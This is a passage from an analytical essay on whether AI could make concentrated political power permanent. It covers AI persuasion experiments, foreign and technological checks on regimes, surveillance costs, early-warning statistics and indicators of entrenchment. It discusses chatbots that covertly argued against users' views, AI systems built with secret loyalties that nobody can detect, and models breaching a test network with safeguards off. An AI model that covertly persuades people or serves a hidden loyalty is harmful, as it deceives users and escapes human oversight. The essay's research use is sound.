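Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed the same way, but only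 two were statistically significant, and they are not certain why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, because someone may ask about fewer political subjects without changing their opinions.

A ruler might instead use AI to persuade people deliberately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues in June 2026, reported that AI was more persuasive than every kind of human persuader tested, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about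 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

However, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. If it decayed at a steady rate, it halved every three or four months. So although the AI changes people's minds better than any debater, it is far from able to hold their views fixed.

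The conversations in that study were also openly persuasive, and people had agreed to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to the AI companion that Amodei fears, randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Even if every eight weeks added another point and none of it wore off, a shift of 50 points would take almost eight years.

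Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. But a dictatorship could require a weekly conversation with an AI at every school and workplace, and the 21-point figure might then be more relevant than the 1-point figure. People who know they are being watched may only pretend to agree, though, as they did in Kuran's account of Eastern Europe. None of these experiments covers children who grow up with a single AI tutor and never hear another view.

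There is little evidence of how well AI persuades people outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world. AISI mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit members and of influence operations using it to produce content in many languages, but notes that these examples don't show how well it works.

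Taken together, the experiments suggest that public opinion is easy to change but hard to keep from changing again. Costello and colleagues found that AI could substantially increase belief in a conspiracy theory, and that a later correction reversed the effect. A ruler who relied on persuasion would have to keep repeating it and keep everyone else from answering. A monopoly on AI might let the ruler do this forever with little effort, but the beliefs would depend on the monopoly and could change again within months if it failed.

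### Locking in rights or democracy

The same methods could protect things worth keeping. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from ever being locked in. A democracy that any future majority can abolish is always at risk, and AI soldiers and officials that nobody could retrain to break the constitution would reduce that risk.

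Holding values fixed could make people's own mistakes permanent. Very few provisions of the US Constitution were unamendable, but one of them protected the import of slaves until 1808. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future would risk including errors that nobody can see yet.

New technology can also undermine a rule that seems safe to preserve forever, such as "one person, one vote". If software copies of people could vote, whoever owned the most computers could win every election by making more copies. If they could not vote, the rule might exclude most of the people alive. Today's voters can't sensibly decide this for all time, and an official or AI with the power to interpret the rule later would have a large share of the power the rule was supposed to limit.

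Narrow prohibitions should be safer than broad principles because they tolerate small errors. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction need not judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops all the flagrant ones. Similarly, military AI can refuse to help anyone cancel an election without a complete theory of democracy. But the same tolerance would also help a system whose only task was to keep one party in office.

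A benign lock also needs some way for people to correct it, and a would-be dictator may take control of any such procedure, as Orbán did in Hungary. A required delay can make this harder while still allowing change. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so a party that wins one landslide can't rewrite the rules before voters have a chance to remove it.

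## Rival states, shocks and challenges from outside

Even if a ruler's machines never disobeyed and the ruler's aims never changed, other states could still overthrow the regime. In the earlier calculation from Svolik's figures, foreign intervention alone kept the exit rate at 0.21% a year, three times the rate that would give a half-life of a thousand years. The argument for permanence therefore depends on its third premise, that a ruler with AI could also suppress challenges from outside.

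### How outsiders have ended entrenched orders

Nazi Germany ended only because foreign armies defeated it. The officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 failed, and his forces kept fighting until Soviet troops reached the centre of Berlin. The victors determined what came next. The western zones became a democracy within four years, and the Soviet zone became East Germany.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives other examples, including the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when a small Spanish force and its native allies destroyed it. The empire's local enemies supplied most of the soldiers. The conquest replaced one empire with another, and Spain ruled Mexico for the next 300 years.

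Japan's rulers had almost completely suppressed guns during a long period of isolation. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, they began to rearm, presumably because they feared a fight with better-equipped foreigners. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had ruled since 1603, lost power 15 years later without a foreign invasion. An observer in 1852 who applied the 3/n rule to about 250 years of Tokugawa rule would have put the yearly chance of the shoguns losing power at no more than 1.2%. That estimate would not have reflected the sharp rise in danger that was about to come.

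The Soviet Union collapsed without foreign military intervention. Caplan argues that party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in non-totalitarian societies were richer and happier. Svolik's count of foreign interventions leaves out this kind of pressure, so the 0.21% figure probably understates the danger regimes face from outside. Even a country with an entrenched regime can still change as long as the world around it stays open.

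### Who leads in AI

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could escape all these dangers. It would need uncontested military and economic superiority, as many loyal AI systems as it had tasks for, copies of everything essential kept in many places, and enough surveillance to stop anyone else from arming.

Nobody has uncontested superiority today, though the United States is far ahead in hardware. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, among the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was a Google site about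 the size of Horinger, so by this measure China is roughly two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The best models are much closer together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examines models whose files anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Companies may have had stronger private models before then, so the true lag could be longer.

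Other tests show a wider gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the cyberattack abilities of a later model from the same Chinese company with those of the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers.

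How much a six-month lag matters may depend on the kind of competition. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated computer network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two models named in the title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A rival one generation behind could lose every time in a contest like this, but in most other kinds of competition it would do the same things a little later or less well.

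Policy will partly determine whether the hardware gap lasts. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and blame American export controls for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. China also rents computers abroad, though their foreign owners could cut off access. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

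Rival companies also share the American lead. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google close behind. A president who took control of all three companies would be far closer to dominance than any of their chief executives is.

### Loyal machines, spare copies and surveillance

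For surveillance, a dominant institution would need at most one loyal AI system for every person on Earth, watching around the clock. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. That comes to $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, about six times the world's annual output. They cite past falls in the price of computation of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. After a 6-fold fall, the surveillance would still cost about as much as the world produces in a year, but a 300-fold fall would reduce the cost to $2.3 trillion, less than the world now spends on its armed forces.

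There are also far too few chips at present. Eight A100s do roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so Colossus 2 could run fewer than half a million such watchers, too few to cover Malta's population. But according to Epoch AI, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a single site could run enough watchers for everyone on Earth in about eight years, if chip factories and power stations could keep up.

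Such complete surveillance is probably unnecessary. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, settling in space beyond its reach, or creating a similarly powerful institution. Watching other AI systems may be harder than watching people, because a weaker system might not understand what a more capable one was doing. The institution would therefore have to keep its own AI as capable as any other or ban more capable systems.

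Outsiders can already use satellite images to estimate a rival's AI computing capacity. Cottier and Bye bought images of data centres at Horinger, counted the rooftop cooling units and estimated how much heat, and therefore how much computing, each building could handle. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This method is good enough to detect a giant data centre, but it can't reveal a better algorithm, a stolen model or who is renting computers in another country.

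Chip factories are harder to duplicate than software. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. An institution that lost both suppliers could run its existing chips for some years but could not replace them. To be safe from a regional disaster or a blockade, it would need duplicates of the whole supply chain, and no country has even one complete chain.

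### Routes to dominance

A country could gain a decisive lead if AI took over research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. By its calculation, the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. If progress became ten times faster, a lag of 93 days would equal about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The follower's research would accelerate too, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into military superiority before the follower developed the same technology. The gap in hardware might then matter more than the gap between models, because the country with more chips could run more AI researchers.

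Rivals could also become dominant together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. A pact between them to keep advanced AI from everyone else would leave other countries with little means to resist. Each side would normally expect the other to cheat, but Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems the two designed together could enforce the pact. Each government would need to be sure that the other had not built a secret loyalty into these systems, and nobody can reliably check for that today.

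A world government might arise by consent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that one has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so the fact that none has formed yet is weak evidence that none ever will. This is fair, but it shows only that a world government is possible, and one need not be a dictatorship.

### What stands in the way

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to conquest. North Korea has one of the world's smaller economies, yet its warheads make invading it extremely dangerous. Outproducing a nuclear power would therefore not be enough to gain uncontested superiority over it. A state would have to find its submarines, shoot down nearly every missile or disable its command systems, with almost no room for error. AI might eventually make this possible.

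Technological leads have also been hard to keep. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, helped by plans that spies had taken from Los Alamos. Stealing an AI model could be even more useful, because the thief gets a working copy as well as the design. But the thief would need chips to run it, and a large lead in hardware would be harder to steal.

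Rivals might also act before a leader achieved dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear standoff, in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. This works only if the rivals would notice the bid in time and sabotage it successfully, and the leader believes this beforehand. A leader that expected sabotage might hide its work or hurry to finish it. The saboteurs could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and start a war.

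Rapid progress would make such mistakes more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. The paper quotes his brother Robert, who thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one the administration reached.

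### Several locked-in powers

If these obstacles prevented any one state from dominating, the world might settle into the deadlocked autocratic blocs that Amodei described. Their rivalry could preserve some of the outside pressures that Bostrom thought a bad world government would escape, and a quarrel between blocs could give a population a chance to rebel. If there were three independent blocs, each with a half-life of a thousand years, there would be a 50% chance that at least one would open up within about 330 years.

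But the deterrence that protects a bloc from conquest would also discourage outsiders from helping a rebellion against its ruler. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments did not intervene, partly because they feared a nuclear war. An outside threat also gives a ruler an excuse for repression. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates fight a permanent war that none can win, and the war helps each keep its people poor and obedient.

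Competition would probably keep the blocs' technology changing but do little to free their populations. If all three were dictatorships of similar wealth, their subjects would have no example of a richer, freer country like the one that, in Caplan's account, undermined Soviet belief. Even a free neighbour might have less influence if AI made everyone rich under any system, because its freedom would no longer make it visibly richer.

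The rivals might also cooperate against change. They could hand over each other's exiles, block foreign broadcasts and agree to stop smaller countries from developing advanced AI. The most hopeful arrangement is for at least one major power to stay open and strong enough to defend itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within each country. This would leave more than one place from which freedom could spread again, though it would do little in the meantime for people inside a closed bloc.

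### Disasters and technical failures

Natural disasters are unlikely to end a well-prepared AI regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant and were the only one, civilisation would have a half-life of nearly 700,000 years. Smaller disasters could also bring down a government, so the risk is higher for a regime that still depends on people. A regime run by machines could survive some disasters that humanity would not. A supervolcano or an asteroid threatens people worldwide mainly because dust could block the sun for years and cause crops to fail. Data centres with nuclear power would keep running, and biological pathogens could not infect them.

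Failures in the regime's own systems seem much more likely. Finnveden and colleagues call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could control all threats, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised, which it could not do in a divided world. The Zero Energy result partly supports this worry, but the same abilities can help defenders find and close gaps first, so we can't tell whether attack or defence will gain more. A regime would also face accidental failures, such as a faulty update that disabled every police robot at once.

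Even if one of these events ended a regime, power might not return to the public. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of ending.

| What ends the regime | Who would probably rule next | Prospect of shared power |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by another state | The victor or its allies | Depends mostly on the victor |
| Insiders lose faith after seeing a freer country | Reformers from the old regime | Fairly good, but needs a freer country to exist |
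| An attacker takes control of the AI systems | The attacker | Poor |
| The AI systems stop working | Whoever can organise people and weapons first | Better the longer the failure lasts |
| A disaster kills most people but spares the machines | The old ruler or the machines | Very poor |

A long breakdown is the most promising of these endings for a world with no free countries left. While the machines were down, the ruler would again need soldiers, officials and workers, who could demand something in return. That need would last only a week if engineers restored the system in that time, but if the chips were ruined and the factories had to start again, people might have years to build institutions before anyone could automate the state a second time.

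## Whether tipping-point statistics could give warning

People who want to stop a democracy from tipping, or to be ready when a dictatorship does, need to know how close the system is to its tipping point. Nobody can directly measure the depth of a political basin. Ecologists have the same problem with lakes and fisheries, so many of them have looked instead for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. If political systems do this too, ordinary records might contain a warning.

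### How slowing down appears in data

Near its resting point, a system recovers from a small disturbance at a rate r, so a fraction e^(−rt) of the disturbance remains after t years. If random shocks of strength s keep arriving, as in the two-basin model, the correlation between the system's state now and its state t years later (its autocorrelation) is also e^(−rt), because a system that recovers slowly stays close to where it was. In each short interval dt, the shocks add s²dt to the system's variance (its average squared distance from the resting point), and recovery removes 2r dt times the current variance. These two effects balance when the variance is s²/(2r).

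| Recovery rate r per year | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Correlation from one year to the next | Variance compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 0.90 | 10 |

When r falls from 1 to 0.1 a year, the year-to-year correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold, although the shocks are no larger. An observer could notice both changes without knowing the system's governing equation, so the method appeals to people who study systems they can't model well.

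However, much of the change comes late. In the two-basin model, the variance has little more than doubled at a pressure of −0.30, which is 78% of the way to the tipping point. It reaches ten times its starting value only at about −0.38, or 99% of the way.

### The record in nature

The best-known case for the method is a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. Experiments with lasers and nerve cells had confirmed that slowing down occurs. Autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the one 34 million years ago that put ice on Antarctica, and variance in the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. The review described the theory for simple models as quite strong, but warned that real data could produce missed transitions and false alarms, and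 that the moment of a transition would remain hard to predict.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues then tested the idea on a whole lake for *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years, they gradually added predatory fish to destabilise the lake's food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Michael Pace and colleagues (2017) later fertilised a lake until the signals crossed limits set in advance, and then stopped. The algae declined, while a lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. So the signals can come early enough to act on, at least when researchers apply the pressure slowly, measure often and have a second lake to compare.

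Results from ordinary monitoring are much worse. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Even when the data were prepared in the way that best helped the signals detect real changes, most did no better than chance. Combining several species helped slightly, and a machine-learning model built for the purpose did poorly. One reason is that only four of the 18 plankton communities had tipped in the way the theory assumes. The records before a change were also short, with a median of 17 years, about as long as Hungary's democratic decline under Orbán.

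Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They tested two signals, the variance and autocorrelation of hive temperature. Suppose we compare a colony that collapsed with one that survived, and guess that the one with the clearer upward trend in a signal is the one that collapsed. With daily temperatures, we would be right 32% of the time using variance and 48% using autocorrelation. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. With readings every 20 minutes, the figures were 53% and 38%. Both signals often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but also in healthy colonies.

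A plain fall in average temperature did a little better, at 57% and 66%, but would have made a poor alarm. At the cut-off that best separated the two groups, the daily averages set off a lasting alarm in three of the five colonies that collapsed and in all five that survived. The more frequent readings set one off in all ten, so they could not have shown which colonies would collapse. Ten colonies are too few for precise rates.

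### When the method fails

The method assumes that slow pressure is wearing the system down. If the pressure is constant and one large shock throws the system into the other basin, r never changes, so the method gives no warning. An assassination or a foreign invasion could end a stable government in this way. Scheffer and colleagues list such shocks and sudden, permanent changes in outside conditions among the reasons for missed transitions.

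Pressure that builds quickly is also a problem, because the statistics take time to change. After r falls, the variance approaches its new level over a period of about 1/(2r), which is five years when r is 0.1. Observers then need several more years of data to be sure of the change. If AI shifted the balance of power between a government and its citizens within three years, the tipping point could pass before anyone had measured the slowdown. Hastings and colleagues report promising results from deep learning on tipping caused by rapid change, but deep learning needs many examples, and there are no past cases of AI-driven concentration of power.

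Observers may also be measuring the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in a system with many dimensions, the signal can be absent from quantities that are not themselves losing stability. A lack of warning signs is therefore no evidence of safety. For example, a country's elections and newspapers might recover from every disturbance as quickly as ever while control of its army passed to a few people with machines that obey them.

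False alarms also have several causes. Hastings and colleagues note that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a system with no tipping point because the shocks to it have become more correlated. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review of the method's limits, concludes that some systems slow down without shifting abruptly, and that in some others an abrupt shift comes without any slowing beforehand.

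Studying only the systems that collapsed makes the method look better than it is. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and found that those that crossed into another state by chance showed warning signals more often than they should have. A system that crosses by chance has usually just made an unusually long run in one direction, which looks like the slow recovery that the method treats as a warning. Someone who searched the records of Germany before 1933 and Chile before 1973 would therefore probably find some apparent slowing even if it had no predictive value. A fair test would also include countries that went through similar crises and stayed democratic.

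### Attempts on states and societies

The most direct application to a society is *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). Marten Scheffer, Timothy Kohler and colleagues used a yearly record of building activity in the American Southwest and found signs of critical slowing down before repeated upheavals in Pueblo society. This is encouraging because the record is long and includes several upheavals. But the study covers one region whose upheavals were already known, so it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate for other societies.

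Work on modern democracies is mostly theoretical. Wiesner, Birdi and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of democracies*, argue that political scientists should study how democracies respond to disturbances, and describe how a disturbance could reinforce itself. For example, rich people may use their influence to reshape institutions in their favour, then use the proceeds to reshape them further. The paper doesn't test for slowing down, but it plots the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, in which Hungary's score clearly declines from 2006 to 2017. As with the bees, the falling average was a more obvious sign of trouble than autocorrelation would have been.

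*Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (Gros, 2017) models institutions that respond to voters' values after a four-year delay. The more sensitive voters are to small departures from what they expect, the longer the system takes to settle after a shock. At about two-thirds of the critical sensitivity, recovery takes around three decades. Past the critical point, the model swings back and forth, in one example about every 25 years, rather than collapsing into dictatorship. The model hasn't been compared with real recoveries. If it is right, the comparison would be difficult, because a country would need centuries of records to show more than a few 30-year recoveries.

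*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), also led by Scheffer, used the lifespans of premodern states, rather than their fluctuations, to test whether states weaken with age. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Kohler, an archaeologist at the university, says there that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

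This is the reverse of the pattern that Uhlig and colleagues found in modern political institutions, whose exit rate falls with age. Both results may be right, since a state can outlast many changes in how it is governed. A mixture of fragile and sturdy states can make the average exit rate fall with age but can't make it rise, so at least some states probably did become weaker. Alternatively, many states that collapsed within a few years may have left no trace, which would make young states look safer than they were. Either way, the finding counts against the idea that a political order becomes steadily harder to remove the longer it lasts, although none of these states had AI.

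### What calm means under concentrated power

In a democracy, slower recovery from scandals, emergencies or disputed elections might mean that the system is losing resilience. Once power is concentrated, the worrying trend is faster recovery. A ruling order that is becoming entrenched should put down each disturbance more quickly and fluctuate less, so variance and autocorrelation should both fall.

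These changes could be far too small to notice. In the two-basin model, an outside pressure of −0.2 can make concentrated power last about 1,500 times longer, but it raises the recovery rate, r, only from 2 to 2.55. The variance falls by about a fifth, and the correlation from one unit of time to the next falls from 0.14 to 0.08. The recovery rate describes the slope near the floor of the valley, while the exit rate depends on the height of the ridge and the size of the shocks, so even a perfect measurement of r could not show that a dictatorship had become near-absorbing.

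Calm may also mean that there have been fewer or smaller shocks. If the shocks halve in size, the variance falls to a quarter and the autocorrelation does not change. Measuring both statistics could therefore help distinguish a government that recovers faster from one that faces less trouble. This matters because a government that has merely been lucky will lose its apparent stability when its luck changes. But if it has found a lasting way to prevent shocks, low variance would suggest a much lower exit rate.

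Some systems even fluctuate less as they approach collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe "critical speeding up", in which recovery gets faster and both variance and autocorrelation fall before a transition. This can happen when a slow change narrows the basin of attraction instead of flattening it. Suppose that in the two-basin model the valley becomes half as wide and the recovery rate doubles. The variance halves, so the system looks more stable. But the barrier is proportional to the recovery rate times the square of the width, so it also halves, and with s at 0.25 the average wait before escape becomes at least 50 times shorter. A dictatorship that crushed every protest within hours but relied on a shrinking group of supporters might behave like this.

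Hidden discontent makes calm even harder to interpret. In the kind of quiet country on the edge of revolution that Kuran described, private opinion has lost stability, but nobody is recording it. Wiesner and colleagues point out that the same can happen in a democracy, where support for anti-democratic ideas may stay hidden until the system is already becoming unstable.

Early-warning statistics could help rulers more than their opponents, because rulers would have better data. A ruler with AI surveillance might be able to track private opinion every day and notice that anger was taking longer to fade after each price rise or arrest. The ruler could then act before the public had any evidence of weakness. Scheffer and colleagues describe something similar in financial markets, where traders who discover a predictable pattern profit from it and so eliminate it.

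### What political data can support

Outsiders mostly have yearly scores, such as V-Dem's. When r is 1, thirty yearly scores carry about as much information about the variance as 23 independent readings. When r is 0.1, each score is so similar to the last that thirty carry only about as much as three. The variance estimate is therefore least reliable when the system is closest to tipping. Going further back adds data, but a country's institutions in 1920 may have little to do with its resilience now.

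The scores are also expert judgments, and an expert may repeat last year's score unless something conspicuous has happened. This repetition would raise the autocorrelation even if the country recovered from disturbances as fast as before. If a country's score doesn't change for twenty years, its variance over that period is zero and its autocorrelation is undefined.

Heavy-tailed jumps are a more basic problem. The formula s²/(2r) assumes many small shocks, but political changes follow the power law that Uhlig and colleagues found. Unless something limits the size of these changes, their variance is infinite for any exponent μ of 3 or below, which covers the whole range of the estimates. Real scores are bounded, so their variance is finite, but it depends mostly on the one or two largest jumps in the record. A country's measured variance would therefore rise sharply after a coup but give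 almost no warning of it.

More frequent data would help with some of this. Researchers could use weekly polls or protest counts, or time how long a parliament takes to regain its ordinary powers after each emergency. Measuring recovery from known disturbances is closer to the theory than inferring it from yearly scores, and Scheffer and colleagues recommend it where practical. It would work best in open countries, where polls are reliable and parliaments have powers to regain.

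Even a much better signal than any yet found would mostly give false alarms, because breakdowns are rare. Suppose that 1% of democracies break down each year, and that a warning system catches 80% of these cases but also raises an alarm in 20% of the others. Only about 4% of its alarms would be followed by a breakdown that year. That is four times the average risk, which would justify a closer look at a country's courts, army and elections, but not emergency powers, which could themselves help someone to concentrate power.

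## Observable signs that power is becoming hard to reverse

Researchers can look for critical slowing down without knowing how a system fails, but we know a good deal about how governments fail. Rulers have lost power when insiders removed them, troops refused to fire on crowds, voters rejected them, heirs changed course, or foreign armies invaded. An observer can check directly whether each of these could still happen.

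| Indicator | What it bears on | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How much force and administration can run without human assent | Mutiny, refusal and leaks | Legislatures, auditors, journalists |
| Who can change the instructions of government AI, and who can inspect them | Refusal by machines, discovery of secret loyalties | Courts, inspectors, AI developers |
| Capability gap between the leading AI holder and everyone else | Pressure from rivals | Independent testers, analysts of satellite images |
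| Share of state revenue that depends on people's work | Strikes and tax refusal | Finance ministries |
| Term limits and succession | Replacement of the leader | Anyone who can read the constitution |
| Independence of courts, election bodies and media | Electoral defeat, adverse rulings | Expert surveys such as V-Dem's |
| Whether officials can still do without an AI system | Withdrawal of the system | Auditors who run shutdown drills |

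### Readings for 2026

Governments still need people to use force and run offices. The figures that get the most attention count the officials who use AI, not the people a government needs to carry out its orders. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov, but each of them could refuse an order. A more useful figure would be the smallest number of people who could carry out a plainly unlawful order, such as arresting a thousand opposition politicians in one night. No government publishes this figure, though a legislature's auditors could estimate it from staffing plans and equipment purchases.

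The number of people who approve an AI system's decisions can be a misleading measure of human oversight, because an officer who approves every recommendation doesn't check anyone's power. Sania and colleagues found that human oversight can become meaningless when users don't follow the procedures for it.

They also found that AI systems run by security and military institutions often escape formal oversight. In the United States, inspectors general would be a natural choice to examine a government AI's instructions, but President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues. If one office can change a system's instructions and nobody outside that office can read them, that is more worrying than secrecy alone. Secrecy is a weak sign because every army hides its systems from outsiders who might tamper with them.

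The gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals looks small on public tests. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind, and several American companies were close together at the top. These tests leave out unreleased models. They also compare developers, but a population should worry about the gap between its government and everyone who might oppose it. That gap could be wide even in a country with no AI company, if the government bought access to the best models and denied it to its citizens.

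Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government could not function for long if people stopped working. Finance ministries publish such figures every year, but the figures can miss a decline in this dependence. Personal income tax also applies to gains from share sales and to the stock that AI companies give their engineers. If AI profits reached the treasury that way, personal income tax revenue could stay high even after the government stopped depending on most people's work.

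Changes to term limits are easy to spot but usually come late in a leader's consolidation of power. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026), a report by the American democracy watchdog Freedom House, finds at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. Six presidents took steps to extend their time in office in 2025 alone. Over 85% of the presidents trying to stay longer govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest govern countries rated Partly Free. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party replaced judges on the highest court before he won a second consecutive term that the constitution forbade, and it abolished term limits only in 2025. Many parliamentary systems have no term limits, so a leader can stay in power without showing this sign, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary for 16 years.

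### Which institutions come under attack first

Democracy was declining in 44 countries in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that the governments of 32 of these countries had increased media censorship since the decline began, 30 had increased repression of civil society organisations, and 25 had reduced the autonomy of the election authority. Elections had become less free and fair in only 20. These totals don't show the order of the attacks, but Nord and colleagues say that checks on the executive are among the first targets. Elections often deteriorate later than other institutions, so someone who waits for a rigged vote may notice the problem very late.

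The United States fits this description. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Only six single-year falls recorded by V-Dem since 2000 were larger than the US fall in 2025. Five followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of power. The US score for legislative constraints on the executive dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

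The scores for American elections did not fall, but V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures describe the 2024 elections. All these scores are judgments, and experts who share a political outlook could make the same mistake. Public records offer a partial check on the scores. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, almost all on minor matters, while the president signed 225 executive orders.

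### How well forecasts perform

Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, looked for early signs of decline in the 2013 scores of countries that Freedom House later downgraded. Among countries rated Free, low economic opportunity was the best predictor of decline. Among Partly Free countries, weak civil society preceded decline, but low election scores did not. Weak rule of law and restricted debate preceded decline in both groups. Bell and Greenberg did not test these signs on other countries or years, so we can't tell how many false alarms the signs would give.

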